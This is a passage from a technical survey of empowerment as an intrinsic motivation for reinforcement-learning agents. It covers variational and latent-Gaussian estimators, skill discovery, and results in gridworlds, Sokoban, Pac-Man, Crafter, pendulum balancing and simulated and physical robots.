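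I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)]

E denotes the average over actions and the results they produce. Barber and Agakov derived this bound in 2004 for other uses. The bound is exact if the decoder is perfect.

The agent with the actions "left" and "right" from the previous section illustrates the gap. "Left" always leads to L, and "right" leads to L half the time. Choosing "right" with probability 0.4 achieves the capacity of 0.322 bits. Given L, a perfect decoder assigns "left" a probability of 0.75. A poorly trained decoder that assigns 0.5 gives a bound of 0.971 − 0.8 = 0.171 bits, about half the true value. A decoder that assigns high probability to the wrong action can even make the bound negative.

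The method takes recorded triples of start state, action sequence and final state. It never needs the probability of a transition, only examples of transitions, and its training loop repeats four steps:

1. Draw an action sequence from a "source" network, carry it out, and record the final state.
2. Train the decoder to assign a high probability to the actions that were really taken. It predicts them one at a time, each from the two states and the previous action.
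3. Train the source to prefer action sequences that the decoder can recover.
4. Train a further network, ψ(s), to predict the resulting empowerment directly from the current state, so that scoring a new state takes a single pass.

This is a learned version of Blahut-Arimoto. With an exact decoder and no further constraint, the ideal update in step 3 reweights action sequences in the same way. The neural version also constrains the entropy of the source, because larger continuous actions could otherwise raise the bound without limit. This constraint rescales the result, so values from runs with different settings aren't comparable. ψ(s) is a fitted approximation to the bound, so it can exceed the true capacity in some states.

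A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, too many for any table to hold, but the computation needed for the neural version grows only linearly with the number of actions and the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende also developed a Monte Carlo version that used a model of the environment, but left it out of their main results because it was less efficient.

The tests of the bound used rooms and mazes of at most 400 states, where Blahut-Arimoto could compute the exact answer. The neural version received only 20-by-20-pixel images as input, and the horizon was five steps. Both methods found the highest empowerment in the middle of a large room, at the center of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a two-room layout. In the two-room case, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00, and the R² was 0.90. If the R² measures how closely the estimates equal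 the exact values, the two figures suggest that the estimates were somewhat off in level but ranked the cells almost perfectly, and an agent that only has to choose between cells needs the ranking.

Mohamed and Rezende then tested the method in scenes with too many states to calculate empowerment exactly. Estimated empowerment was low around a fixed box and high around a movable one. In a scene with a key and a door, it peaked near the key until the agent picked it up, then near the door that the key opened. They also applied the method to a scene with flowing lava and to a simulated chase with continuous actions. These results are plausible, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy than the maze results because there are no exact values to compare them to.

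Mutual information can also be written as I(a; s′ | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | a, s), which requires a model of future states. This is usually harder than modelling actions, as Belikov (2026) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. In a grid, only one action explains a move between two given cells, but an agent in the middle may end up in any of four cells, and a simple Gaussian model would predict a blurred average of them. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this form, with one learned model that predicts future states given the action and another that predicts them without it. Errors in the first model lower the estimate and errors in the second raise it, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The paper acknowledges that such errors may draw the agent towards states where its actions make the future less certain.

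### What skill-discovery methods measure

Mohamed and Rezende's estimate is open-loop. If the agent can instead react to what it sees, an estimator may count information the agent copied from the world as control over it. Belikov describes a dealer who stacks random cards on a table while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, a decoder that sees the stack can recover all ten actions. An estimator that compares the decoder's prediction with how often each action sequence occurs overall therefore gives 10 bits of control, although the robot has had no effect on the stack.

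One remedy is to score each action relative to how predictable it was from what the robot had just seen. A copied action is fully predictable, so the score for the card game falls to 0. But this score is no longer mutual information and can be negative. Belikov's two-card example scores −1 if the dealer removes each card after showing it.

Skill-discovery methods avoid the problem by changing the input of the channel. At the start of an episode, the program draws a random label z, called a latent skill, and gives it to the agent's policy. The agent then chooses every action based on both z and what it observes, so each label stands for a whole way of behaving, such as "go to the far corner and correct for pushes on the way". A decoder tries to identify z from where the agent ends up. Because the program drew z before anything happened, any trace of z in the world must have come through the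 agent's actions. The bound has the same form as before:

I(z; s′ | s) ≥ H(z | s) + E[log q(z | s′, s)]

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra's variational intrinsic control works this way, and they used it for their reactive agents on noisy grids. The quantity measures how many of the agent's learned skills an observer could tell apart by their results. It can't exceed the closed-loop capacity, because each skill is one of the policies that the capacity covers. It also can't exceed log₂ K bits for K skills, so an agent with 16 skills scores at most 4 bits, even if it could do much more.

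Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, moves further from empowerment. It fixes the distribution of skills instead of optimizing it. Its decoder must recognize the skill from any state along the way, not only the last. DIAYN also rewards acting randomly within each skill. Its full objective, I(s; z) + H(a | s, z), describes a set of skills over all the states the agent visits, while empowerment describes a single state.

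A perfect score may therefore reflect very little control. Belikov imagines an agent that starts in the middle of a disk and can see its exact position. It can divide the disk into thin wedges, assign one to each skill, and take one tiny step into the right wedge. The decoder identifies every skill, although the agent has hardly moved. Adding more skills only makes the wedges thinner. DIAYN also discourages two skills from passing through the same state, even if they are useful alternatives.

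### Latent Gaussian channels

In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) returned to the linear Gaussian channel and used neural networks to learn representations that fit its linear assumption. One encoder compresses observations into short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, and another does the same for action sequences. A third network takes the latent state and outputs a matrix G. They train the networks so that G times the latent action sequence predicts the latent final state, and so that decoders can reconstruct the original observations and actions. They then estimate empowerment by applying water-filling to the singular values of G.

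The method needs only recorded trajectories, which may be images, and not the equations of motion or a trained source. It assumes that some encoding makes the dynamics approximately linear in the actions. The results also depend on the scale of that encoding. If the encoder halves every latent state and the decoder doubles it, the reconstruction is just as good, but the singular values of G are half as large. Because the method fixes the latent noise at variance 1, the estimated capacity falls. The estimate in bits therefore means little by itself, but it can still be used to compare states scored by the same trained network.

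Zhao and colleagues compared their estimator with Mohamed and Rezende's, a later variational method by Karl and colleagues that can react to observations, and two skill-discovery methods, including DIAYN. For a ball in a box, all five methods correctly placed the highest empowerment in the middle. On the pendulum, only Zhao's and Karl's methods produced maps that resembled the reference solution. Of the agents trained on estimates from the three empowerment methods, only those using Zhao's consistently stabilized the pendulum upright. The average estimates from Zhao's method also varied less than those from the other methods across ten training runs with different random seeds.

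When the pendulum was shown only as 64-by-64-pixel images, Zhao's method gave the upright position a high value, but Mohamed and Rezende's method didn't. Mohamed and Rezende had found a near-perfect match in mazes, so a variational estimate that is accurate in a small room can still be wrong on a system as simple as a pendulum.

Zhao's method matched the reference map best, but the comparison favors it because the map comes from Salge and colleagues' three-step linear Gaussian formula, which relies on the same main assumption. The experiments are good evidence that variational training can be unstable and can miss the upright position, which also has high empowerment in Monte Carlo estimates. They are weaker evidence that the latent Gaussian estimate is unbiased, which is true only if the learned channel is linear and Gaussian.

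### Why a lower bound can rank states wrongly

A variational estimate can fall short of empowerment in two ways. In Belikov's account, the variational bound is at most the mutual information under the current policy, which is at most the capacity. The first gap closes if the decoder is perfect, and the second closes if the policy maximizes the mutual information. If both gaps were the same size in every state, they wouldn't affect an agent's comparisons between states, but nothing ensures this.

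Error in the decoder can sustain itself. Suppose the agent can reach eight distinct results from state A, for 3 bits, and four from state B, for 2 bits. State A is unfamiliar, so the decoder gives the correct action a probability of only 0.25, and the bound is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. In state B the probability is 0.8, and the bound is 2 − 0.32 = 1.68 bits. An agent that maximizes the bound goes to B, so the decoder gets more training there while A stays unfamiliar.

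The guarantee also holds only for averages over data the decoder wasn't trained on. A decoder tested on its own training examples may have memorized which action preceded which result. If so, the estimate then includes control that doesn't exist, as the estimate from counting did with the 100 useless commands.

Contrastive estimators, another kind of variational bound, also have a ceiling. A network is given N candidate pairings of an action and a result and must pick out the real one. The bound is log N minus the network's average error, so with 256 candidates it can never exceed 8 bits, and states with capacities of 10 and 12 bits could get the same estimate. If the false results come from other situations, the network can also reject them without considering the action. In Belikov's example from a strategy game, the true result shows the player's own base a few seconds later, while the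 false ones show other parts of the map. The estimate then includes information that the current state provides about the future, which isn't control.

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) avoids this by learning a copy of the policy that collected the data, then sampling the alternatives from that copy given the same current state. A second learned model supplies the future states. The paper notes that errors in either model bias the estimate. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* applies contrastive estimation to text.

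Even with a perfect decoder, the estimate falls short of the capacity if the policy choosing the actions is not the best one. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly at random, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit. A longer horizon can widen this gap. In one state of a small example with a trap, choosing uniformly among all five-step sequences gives 0.19 bits, because most of them end in the trap. Another state gives 0.46 bits, so the first seems to offer less than half as much control, but their capacities are 1.00 and 1.01 bits.

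A method that scores one action at a time can miss an agent's control entirely. Belikov considers an agent that makes two binary choices and sees nothing until the end, when it learns only whether they differed. Neither choice alone gives any information about the result, so an estimator that has no memory of the first choice reports 0 bits at each step. Together the two choices determine the result, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

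Most work in high-dimensional environments measures effective empowerment rather than the larger channel capacity. Ji and colleagues classify skill-discovery methods as estimators of effective empowerment, and wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier work that maximizes the capacity at scale in high-dimensional, continuous environments. Their exact results come from small grids. A low value from a skill-discovery method may mean that the agent has few options, that it has not learned to use the options it has, or that the decoder can't identify them.

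## What empowerment maximization does in gridworlds and games

### Moving toward controllable objects

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues placed a single box on the open grid, where all cells otherwise have the same empowerment, and calculated five-step empowerment for each cell around it. They mapped the results without simulating an agent, but an empowerment maximizer would move toward cells with higher empowerment.

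If the box can't move, an agent right next to it can reach 58 cells instead of 61. The agent can't enter the box's cell, and the two farthest cells in the straight line behind the box are too many steps away when it has to go around. The agent's empowerment falls from 5.93 bits to 5.86.

A pushable box has the opposite effect if the sensor reports both the agent's position and the box's. Two routes to the same cell then count as different results if they leave the box in different places. Empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits close to it. The higher value corresponds to roughly 220 combinations of agent and box positions.

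This attraction depends on the sensor and the horizon. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, every cell scores 5.93 bits again, because a box that always gives way doesn't affect where the agent can go. A box more than five cells away has no effect on five-step empowerment, so five-step empowerment doesn't guide an agent that starts farther away toward the box.

### Moving to well-connected places

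Klyubin and colleagues' other example was a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. The sensor reports the agent's position, so empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of reachable cells:

| Steps | Lowest empowerment in the maze | Highest empowerment in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) |
| 2 | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) |
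| 5 | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) |
| 10 | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) |

One-step empowerment depends only on how many walls surround a cell. Ten-step empowerment roughly falls as the average distance from a cell to all the others rises, so an empowerment maximizer should move to a cell that is close to most of the maze. Jung and colleagues call such a place "the best guess" for where to wait when the goal is still unknown.

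A local count may not match a global property because, as Salge and colleagues point out in their survey, the world may change completely just beyond the horizon. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that states of high empowerment are central in a more abstract sense, based on distances between probability distributions over future states. The most central state in this sense may not be the physical middle of the map. In one of their gridworlds, an empowerment-maximizing agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top gives access to areas it otherwise can't enter. The agent fetches the key, then goes to the center of the grid.

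Doorways can also have high empowerment, depending on the horizon. Ji and colleagues divided a grid into two rooms joined by a narrow opening. With an average horizon of one or two steps, empowerment was high in the doorway and in the middle of each room. With about twenty steps, the high values were around the doorway. The maps in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* show a similar pattern for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with peaks at the two corridor junctions and low values in corners and dead ends.

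Noise can reverse this preference. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) uses a 16-by-16 grid where a move reaches the intended cell only 20% of the time. The high-value states lie near walls and corners and in a dead end, probably because walls limit how far off course a failed move can take the agent, which makes the results of its actions easier to predict.

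### Rebuilding the surroundings

In a maze the agent can only change its own position. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, by Salge, Glackin and Polani, puts agents in a small three-dimensional world of earth blocks that they can rearrange, inspired by Minecraft. On each turn, an agent can move or pick up, place or destroy a block, and it can carry one block at a time. For each possible action, the program works out the resulting state, tries 1,000 random 15-step action sequences from there, and counts the distinct positions where they end. The agent takes the action with the highest count.

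Salge and colleagues tested three kinds of body in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. After 1,000 turns, the results differed:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels.
- A flying agent cleared the blocks from the middle of the world, because they only got in its way.
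- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually left the ground as it was, since it could never get back out of a hole.

The climbing agent's finished world gave less empowerment to the other two bodies, and the flying agent's world also suited its builder best. This is good evidence that the rule adapts to what an agent's body can do. However, the choice of sensor limited what the agents would build. The program compared only final positions, so blocks affected an agent's empowerment only by helping or hindering its movement.

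### Avoiding death

Death reduces empowerment to 0, so an empowerment maximizer should avoid it even without a separate penalty for dying. Klyubin and colleagues noted that this would make empowerment useful in a maze with a predator, where a map of average distances wouldn't help.

Salge and colleagues tested the argument by adding lava to their block world. An agent that touches lava can no longer move. In the first test, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the world. Nearly all agents immediately took a block from a safe spot, placed it over the stream and crossed. The agents compared only the states one action away, so they didn't plan the bridge as a whole. They built it because picking up the block and then placing it each increased the number of positions they could reach within 15 steps.

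In the second test, lava started in one corner and spread every five turns. None of the agents died in about 50 trials. Most often, the agent stood on a block it had placed at the level of the lava. Sometimes this was an island of one block, where the agent then did nothing. Other agents sealed themselves underground and dug tunnels, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. These differences came from the random sampling of action sequences. Early on, the lava cut off few positions and had little influence on the agents' choices. The agents had an exact model of how the lava would spread, so the trials don't show how well the rule protects an agent that misunderstands a danger.

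### Playing Sokoban and Pac-Man without a goal

Games often require longer plans, which means far more action sequences. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, used a pruned version of empowerment that keeps only a few sequences:

1. Calculate empowerment and the distribution over action sequences that achieves it.
2. Sort the sequences into a fixed number of groups, so that knowing the group gives as much information as possible about the final state.
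3. From each group, keep the sequence that contributes most to the mutual information.

In a grid with walls, this reduced 4,096 six-step sequences to four, and very often one of the four led through a doorway.

They then added a "soft horizon". The program considers sequences of n actions and roughly forecasts the m steps after each one by averaging over all possible m-step continuations. It groups sequences whose forecasts overlap, treating them as similar strategies. From each group, it picks the sequence expected to lead to the most empowerment.

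Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to marked positions and can't pull them. Anthony and colleagues removed the marked positions, so the player had no goal. In one scenario, a box blocked the door to another room. The player had to select two of the 256 possible four-step sequences, using a forecast of three more steps. In 95.3% of the outcomes over 1,000 runs, the player pushed the box to one side of the door or into the doorway. The researchers expected that most people would also move the box if they knew that an unknown task would follow.

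A harder scenario had three boxes, each in a small puzzle where a wrong push would trap it permanently. The 268 million possible 14-step sequences led to 229 different states, and only 13 of the sequences fully recovered a box, meaning they got it out as far as possible. The player selected four sequences, using a forecast of five more steps. In 100 runs, its selection included a full recovery of the first box 81 times, the second 43 times and the third 69 times. Only one sequence recovered the third box, and four end states picked at random would include its end state less than 2% of the time, so the method was clearly finding plans that matter in the game.

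The Pac-Man experiment complicates the argument about death. Three ghosts chased the player through a maze, and the score was the number of turns the player survived. Anthony and colleagues ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of n and m. Without a forecast (m = 0), the player didn't try to avoid the ghosts, and increasing n didn't help, because a plan that ended in death counted as one more reachable result, as valuable as one that ended somewhere safe. Performance improved with a one-step forecast and improved further with each additional step.

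An agent therefore avoids death because it would have zero empowerment afterward only if it rates each state by what it could do from there. The agents in the block world always did this, because the program calculated empowerment for the state each action led to.

When no other ghosts were near, the Pac-Man player also moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost was right behind it, which the researchers found unintuitive. A ghost in that position is completely predictable, which gives the player more control over the future, including the option of dying whenever it chooses.

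### Avoiding unpredictable agents

A ghost that follows a known rule can add to the player's control, but an agent that moves at random reduces it. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents on a flat surface. The first chose its direction to maximize four-step empowerment over its position and speed. The second came toward it, either in a straight line or turning at random.

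Most of the first agent's paths ended in a collision when the second agent moved in a straight line, but only three did when it turned at random. Colliding with a predictable agent reduces the first agent's empowerment only slightly because its bounce is predictable. Deep overlap between the two agents can even increase empowerment, since the force that pushes them apart lets the first agent reach more places. Colliding with an unpredictable agent makes the first agent's future uncertain, so its actions become harder to tell apart by their results.

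Empowerment maximization therefore predicts that the agent will avoid uncertainty, and that it will avoid collisions only as a side effect. If collisions broke the agent's motors, it would avoid both predictable and unpredictable ones. What the agent can predict also depends on its model of the world, so a neighbor that follows a strict rule is still a source of noise to an agent that doesn't know the rule.

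Anthony and colleagues showed that counting available moves misses the effect of unpredictable controls. Their player started on top of a wall between two rooms and could drop into either, but couldn't climb back. With no noise, the soft-horizon method went east in 51.8% of runs and west in the rest. In a second test, the east room had a 50% chance of rotating the controls for a whole run, so that "south" moved the player east, for example. The method then chose the west room in all 1,000 runs. A method that maximized the average number of available moves didn't significantly change its choices. The player can reach as many cells with rotated controls, but it can't predict which action leads where.

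### Gathering resources and tools

These worlds are small, and in most of them the agent has an exact model of what its actions do. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested empowerment maximization in Crafter, a much larger survival game in which the player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. The player has 17 actions and observes only part of the world, encoded as 1,345 numbers.

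The method trains two policies. The first learns a range of distinguishable skills from many states, which gives an estimate of how much control the agent has in each state. The second learns to reach the states where that estimate is high. In each training episode, the agent follows the second policy and then carries out one of the skills.

After a billion steps of training without any reward from the game, the agent consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run. The best earlier exploration-driven methods had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table, used it to make tools, and dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

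The choice of sensor explains part of this result. Ji, Lin and colleagues measured empowerment over the agent's inventory because the agent might otherwise have learned skills such as lowering its own health. An agent that seeks control over its inventory has a direct reason to collect things, so its gathering is weaker evidence about empowerment in general than its survival behavior. Early in training, the agent also built a "house" of plants and crafting tables while defending itself against enemies. The building is harder to interpret because placing an item also changes the inventory, and the published example comes from a single training run.

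### Keeping options and never using them

The first failure is that a maximizer may hold on to its options indefinitely, because using one often means giving up others. In the Sokoban example with the blocked door, when Anthony and colleagues extended the forecast from three steps to five, the player stopped clearing the door. In 92.7% of the outcomes, it stood next to the box and left it where it was. From there it could still push the box to either side, which gave it 38 possible results, or 5.25 bits. Clearing the door straight away would have left it with 31, or 4.95 bits.

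A person who needed something from the other room would push the box aside and accept the loss of 0.3 bits. The maximizer has no such need, so it has no reason to choose a side. The two policies in *Scaling Empowered Agents* reflect the same limitation. The policy that seeks control only moves the agent into a good position, and the agent needs a separate set of skills to use it. Someone still has to decide which of the things the agent can do are useful.

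### Getting stuck at a local peak

An agent can also end up with far less empowerment than it could have. If it compares only the states one action away, it moves to states with higher empowerment until it reaches a local maximum, as Tiomkin and colleagues note. Every available move would then lower its empowerment, so it stays where it is, even if a state with much higher empowerment is a few steps away.

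For example, suppose an agent with a two-step horizon is in the middle of a three-by-three room. A long corridor leads from the middle of one wall to an open field. The agent can reach 10 cells from where it stands, 9 from the cell in front of the exit, 7 from the first cell of the corridor, and 5 from farther along. In the field it could reach 13. The agent would have to give up some empowerment to get there, so it stays in the room.

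A longer horizon would solve this case because the agent would look far enough ahead to reach the field. Randomness can help too. Salge and colleagues found that errors from sampling only 1,000 sequences sometimes moved their block-world agents off a local peak.

### Valuing useless control

In the box world, an agent gains up to 1.86 bits of empowerment by standing near the pushable box, whether or not anyone needs the box moved. Belikov describes a more extreme case, which he calls "camping on a toy": an agent stays with a controllable object that has many states, much as some people get hooked on computer games. Limited resources could force the agent to leave, and so could other agents who make the toy less controllable by interfering with it. But agents don't have to stop if each keeps to its own toy.

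Empowerment can also include options that an agent would almost never take. The block-world agent that couldn't climb had a high estimated empowerment on the surface because it could dig down to many positions below. It almost never dug down, because it would have been stuck in the hole. One proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", counts only the states from which the agent could return.

Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give the agent almost no ability to increase its reward. This can happen when the reward depends on things the agent doesn't control. It can also happen in continuous worlds, where the agent may be able to reach a huge number of distinguishable states that are so close together that any smoothly varying reward is nearly the same in each.

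Even when the reward is equally likely to depend on any state, more empowerment doesn't always mean more reward on average. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can reliably reach either of two places with a state from which it can reach any of three, but less reliably. The first state has more empowerment, but the second gives a higher average reward once the agent learns which places are valuable, because the agent can choose among three places.

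## What empowerment maximization does in robots and physical control

In a gridworld, an agent that finds the cell with the highest empowerment can stop there. A pole, a bicycle or a legged robot keeps moving under gravity and momentum, so an agent that controls one has to keep acting to stay in a state of high empowerment, and sometimes it can't stay there at all. Researchers have studied empowerment in these systems mostly on balancing problems and mostly in simulation.

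### Balancing a pole without a goal

Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard exercise in control theory. The pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a straight track, and the controller can only push the cart left or right. Normally a designer specifies the goal of keeping the pole upright. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues left out that goal and had a simulated controller maximize empowerment instead.

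The controller has two actions, a force of 10 newtons to the left or to the right, and each lasts 0.06 seconds. Ten actions in a row take 0.6 seconds and allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. The sensor reading is the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 equal bins that run from flat on one side to flat on the other, each about 1.8 degrees wide. Because small differences at the start can grow large, the program tries every sequence from 625 slightly different versions of the state it is scoring. It then computes the channel capacity with Blahut's algorithm.

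At each step, the controller applies the force that leads to the state with higher ten-step empowerment. This balances the pole, even though the controller looks no more than eleven actions ahead and is given no target angle.

For a pole that starts at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is vertical. It declines as the pole leans, then drops abruptly to zero at a critical angle, beyond which a 10-newton force is too weak to stop the fall. The pole stops moving once it lies flat on the cart, so all 1,024 action sequences end in the same bin and empowerment is zero, as it is after death in the gridworlds.

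However, the upright state has about 0.07 bits less empowerment than some states in which the pole leans to one side but is swinging back fast enough to pass the vertical. Those states have more because ten actions can take the pole to a slightly wider range of angles. Klyubin and colleagues found that the controller can't bring the pole into such a state with its own pushes, although an experimenter could start it there. The controller couldn't hold the pole there either, since the pole's speed immediately carries it onward. The controller therefore ends up balancing the pole near the vertical, where it can keep empowerment high. Predicting behavior from a map of empowerment also requires knowing which states the agent can reach and maintain.

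Maximizing empowerment is not guaranteed to produce the behavior a designer wants. Someone might want the pole to fall to the right, for example, and this controller would always prevent that. But Klyubin and colleagues point out that an upright pole is a good starting point even for that goal, because it is easy to drop, while a fallen pole can't be raised again.

### The pendulum, the bicycle and the acrobot

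Jung and colleagues simulated three more systems using the same rule of moving to the best next state. In the main tests, the program had the equations of motion.

The pendulum started out hanging down. Its motor could provide at most 5 newton-meters, but holding the pendulum horizontal would have taken 9.8, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With five torques to choose from and a horizon of three actions, the agent compared 125 sequences from each candidate state. It swung the pendulum up without wasted movement and kept it upright for the rest of the 20-second run.

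Jung and colleagues then gave a second controller the goal of reaching the upright position as fast as possible. They computed its behavior with dynamic programming, a method that works backward from a goal through all possible states. The two controllers behaved almost identically, even though the empowerment maximizer looked less than a second ahead and had no goal.

The bicycle moves at 10 km/h. The agent can shift the rider's weight 2 cm to either side, turn the handlebars either way, or do nothing. Once the bicycle leans more than 12 degrees, it has fallen and no action has any further effect. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and tipping speeds, and in many of the other cases no controller could have saved it. In one avoidable failure, an upright bicycle tipping at 20 degrees per second fell in one direction but not in the other, although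 the two cases are mirror images. Sampling error in the empowerment estimate caused this failure, and more samples fixed it. Jung and colleagues didn't compare the bicycle agent with one that had a goal.

The acrobot is a chain of two rods that resembles a gymnast hanging from a high bar who can only bend at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there. Bending with full force in either direction is too crude to hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues had given the agent a third action, "balance", which applies the force recommended by a conventional controller designed for that position.

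The "balance" action is useless for swinging up because it only works very close to the handstand, but it may have made the handstand more attractive to the agent. Near the handstand all three actions differ, so the agent has 3⁵ = 243 different five-step sequences. Elsewhere, "balance" produces the same full force as one of the other two actions, which leaves only 2⁵ = 32. The acrobot is therefore weaker evidence than the pendulum that the rule can find such a position without guidance. A later simulation by Tiomkin and colleagues removes most of this doubt. Their agent had no special balancing action and still balanced a similar double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

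In a further test, Jung and colleagues had their pendulum agent learn the dynamics as it acted. The program raised the score of any action whose result it couldn't yet predict well, which encouraged the agent to try unfamiliar actions. They compared the agent with RMAX, a learning algorithm that had an explicit goal and divided the states into a grid. The empowerment agent settled into its final behavior after 3 episodes of 500 steps, while RMAX took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how fine the grid was.

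After learning, the empowerment agent did worse at the explicit goal, with a cost of about 78 per episode against 53 to 64 for RMAX. This is unsurprising, since only RMAX was trying to reduce that cost. The difference in learning speed is harder to interpret. The empowerment agent used a model that generalizes from a few examples, whereas RMAX had to visit each part of its grid and also discover where the goal was. The test doesn't show how much of the difference came from these advantages and how much from maximizing empowerment.

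Jung and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the kind of task. All three tasks require keeping a system "alive", and failure leaves the agent with no influence. If the task were to hold the pendulum at some oblique angle, an empowerment maximizer would swing it upright anyway. The smooth dynamics also help, because empowerment rises gradually toward the best states and an agent with a short horizon can follow the increase. Local peaks in empowerment, which can trap an agent in a gridworld, didn't stop it here, but Jung and colleagues leave open which properties a system needs for this to work.

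### Why unstable balance points have high empowerment

A pendulum has more empowerment when upright, where the slightest disturbance makes it fall, than when hanging, where it is stable. Tiomkin and colleagues explain this using a linear approximation for small actions, in which empowerment depends on how strongly the system amplifies the agent's actions. The change an action makes grows or shrinks with each time step, and near an unstable point it keeps growing.

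The pendulum shows how large the difference can be. Near the top, a small deviation δ from the vertical follows the equation δ″ = (g/l)δ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the pendulum's length, so the deviation grows exponentially. Near the bottom the sign is reversed, δ″ = −(g/l)δ, and the pendulum swings back. Suppose a brief push adds a small angular speed v. After a time t, it has changed the angle by

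(v/ω) sinh(ωt) at the top and (v/ω) sin(ωt) at the bottom, with ω = √(g/l).

Half a second after a push that gives it speed v, a 1-meter pendulum has moved 0.73v if it started upright and 0.32v if it started hanging down. The push moves the upright pendulum 2.3 times as far, so its effect is easier to detect. For a single push and a sensor with fixed noise, this increases empowerment by at most log₂ 2.3 = 1.2 bits.

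Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small disturbances to a dynamical system grow in the long run. Tiomkin and colleagues show that a generalized form of empowerment, with one action at the start and a very long horizon, leads to a version of these exponents that counts only disturbances the agent can cause. On a simulated pendulum, they tested this version, ordinary empowerment, and a third variant that measures the effect of one action on the whole path that follows. With a motor limited to 1 newton-meter, all three swung the pendulum up in about 10 to 13 seconds and then kept it upright with very small torques. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a pole on a cart.

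The preference for unstable points depends on where the noise comes from. Instability amplifies the effects of random disturbances as well as those of actions. If the only noise were a random torque on the pendulum, both effects would grow by the same factor, and in the linear approximation the upright position would have no advantage. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore include sensor noise, which instability doesn't amplify. The preference also requires a weak motor, since a powerful one can force the pendulum into many positions from any starting position.

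Empowerment maximization thus favors states where small actions, including mistakes, have large effects. An engineer who wanted the pendulum to stay safe if its motor failed would instead leave it hanging down.

### Simulated robots with many moving parts

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues also tested their two-policy method on a simulated four-legged "ant" and a simulated gripper, with no task reward. In an arena with a ball, the full state is 42 numbers, including the ant's joint angles and the ball's position. When empowerment covered all 42, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball, and its learned skills kicked the ball in different directions. The gripper's empowerment covered the positions of three cubes, and the gripper moved behind them and waited within easy reach.

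Agents trained with two older methods, Mohamed and Rezende's variational bound and Zhao and colleagues' latent Gaussian channel, hardly moved in the version with all 42 numbers. In the gripper task, they disturbed the cubes but didn't stay close to them. In the task with the ant and ball, agents trained with Zhao's method occasionally reached the ball and kicked it into a corner, where the ant has less control over it.

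Ji and colleagues' method also failed in one form. Empowerment is defined for a given starting state, but when the decoder took that state into account in the 42-number version, the estimated information was high even though the ant learned only tiny, meaningless movements, just distinctive enough for the decoder to tell the skills apart. For the continuous tasks, Ji and colleagues therefore used a decoder based on a slightly different quantity, which doesn't condition on the starting state in the same way. They also judged the agents by separate measures, such as distance from the ball. The ant's sensible behavior thus comes partly from these choices and doesn't follow from the definition alone.

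A quadruped robot in *Constrained Skill Discovery* (2024) had a similar problem. It was rewarded for learning distinguishable skills, which is related to empowerment but not the same. With this reward alone, the robot did worse than in any other version tested and got stuck in behavior from which it rarely learned to stand up. Ending each episode as soon as the robot's body touched the ground made falling as final as it was for the bicycle, and this was enough for the robot to learn to walk.

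In a group, an agent's control can also depend on what other agents do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* reports that maximizing empowerment produced characteristic forms of organization in simulations of a pair of agents joined by a tendon and of a flock that an agent can steer.

### Physical robots

In 2013, Salge and colleagues wrote that there was "very little current experience" of using empowerment on real robots. The exception was a study that used empowerment to detect a feature of a Sony robot dog's surroundings, not to choose its actions.

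In *CAIMAN*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to push a box to a target, using a reward bonus related to empowerment. The robot also received a task reward only when the box reached the target, and a small penalty for abrupt changes of command. The bonus is the mutual information between the robot's next velocity and the box's next position. To calculate it, the program draws 64 velocities close to the current one, predicts where the box would be after each, and measures how much the predictions differ. If the robot is too far from the box to touch it, all 64 predictions are the same and the bonus is zero. The bonus is a lower bound on one-step empowerment over the box, because the program doesn't search for the distribution of velocities that maximizes the mutual information.

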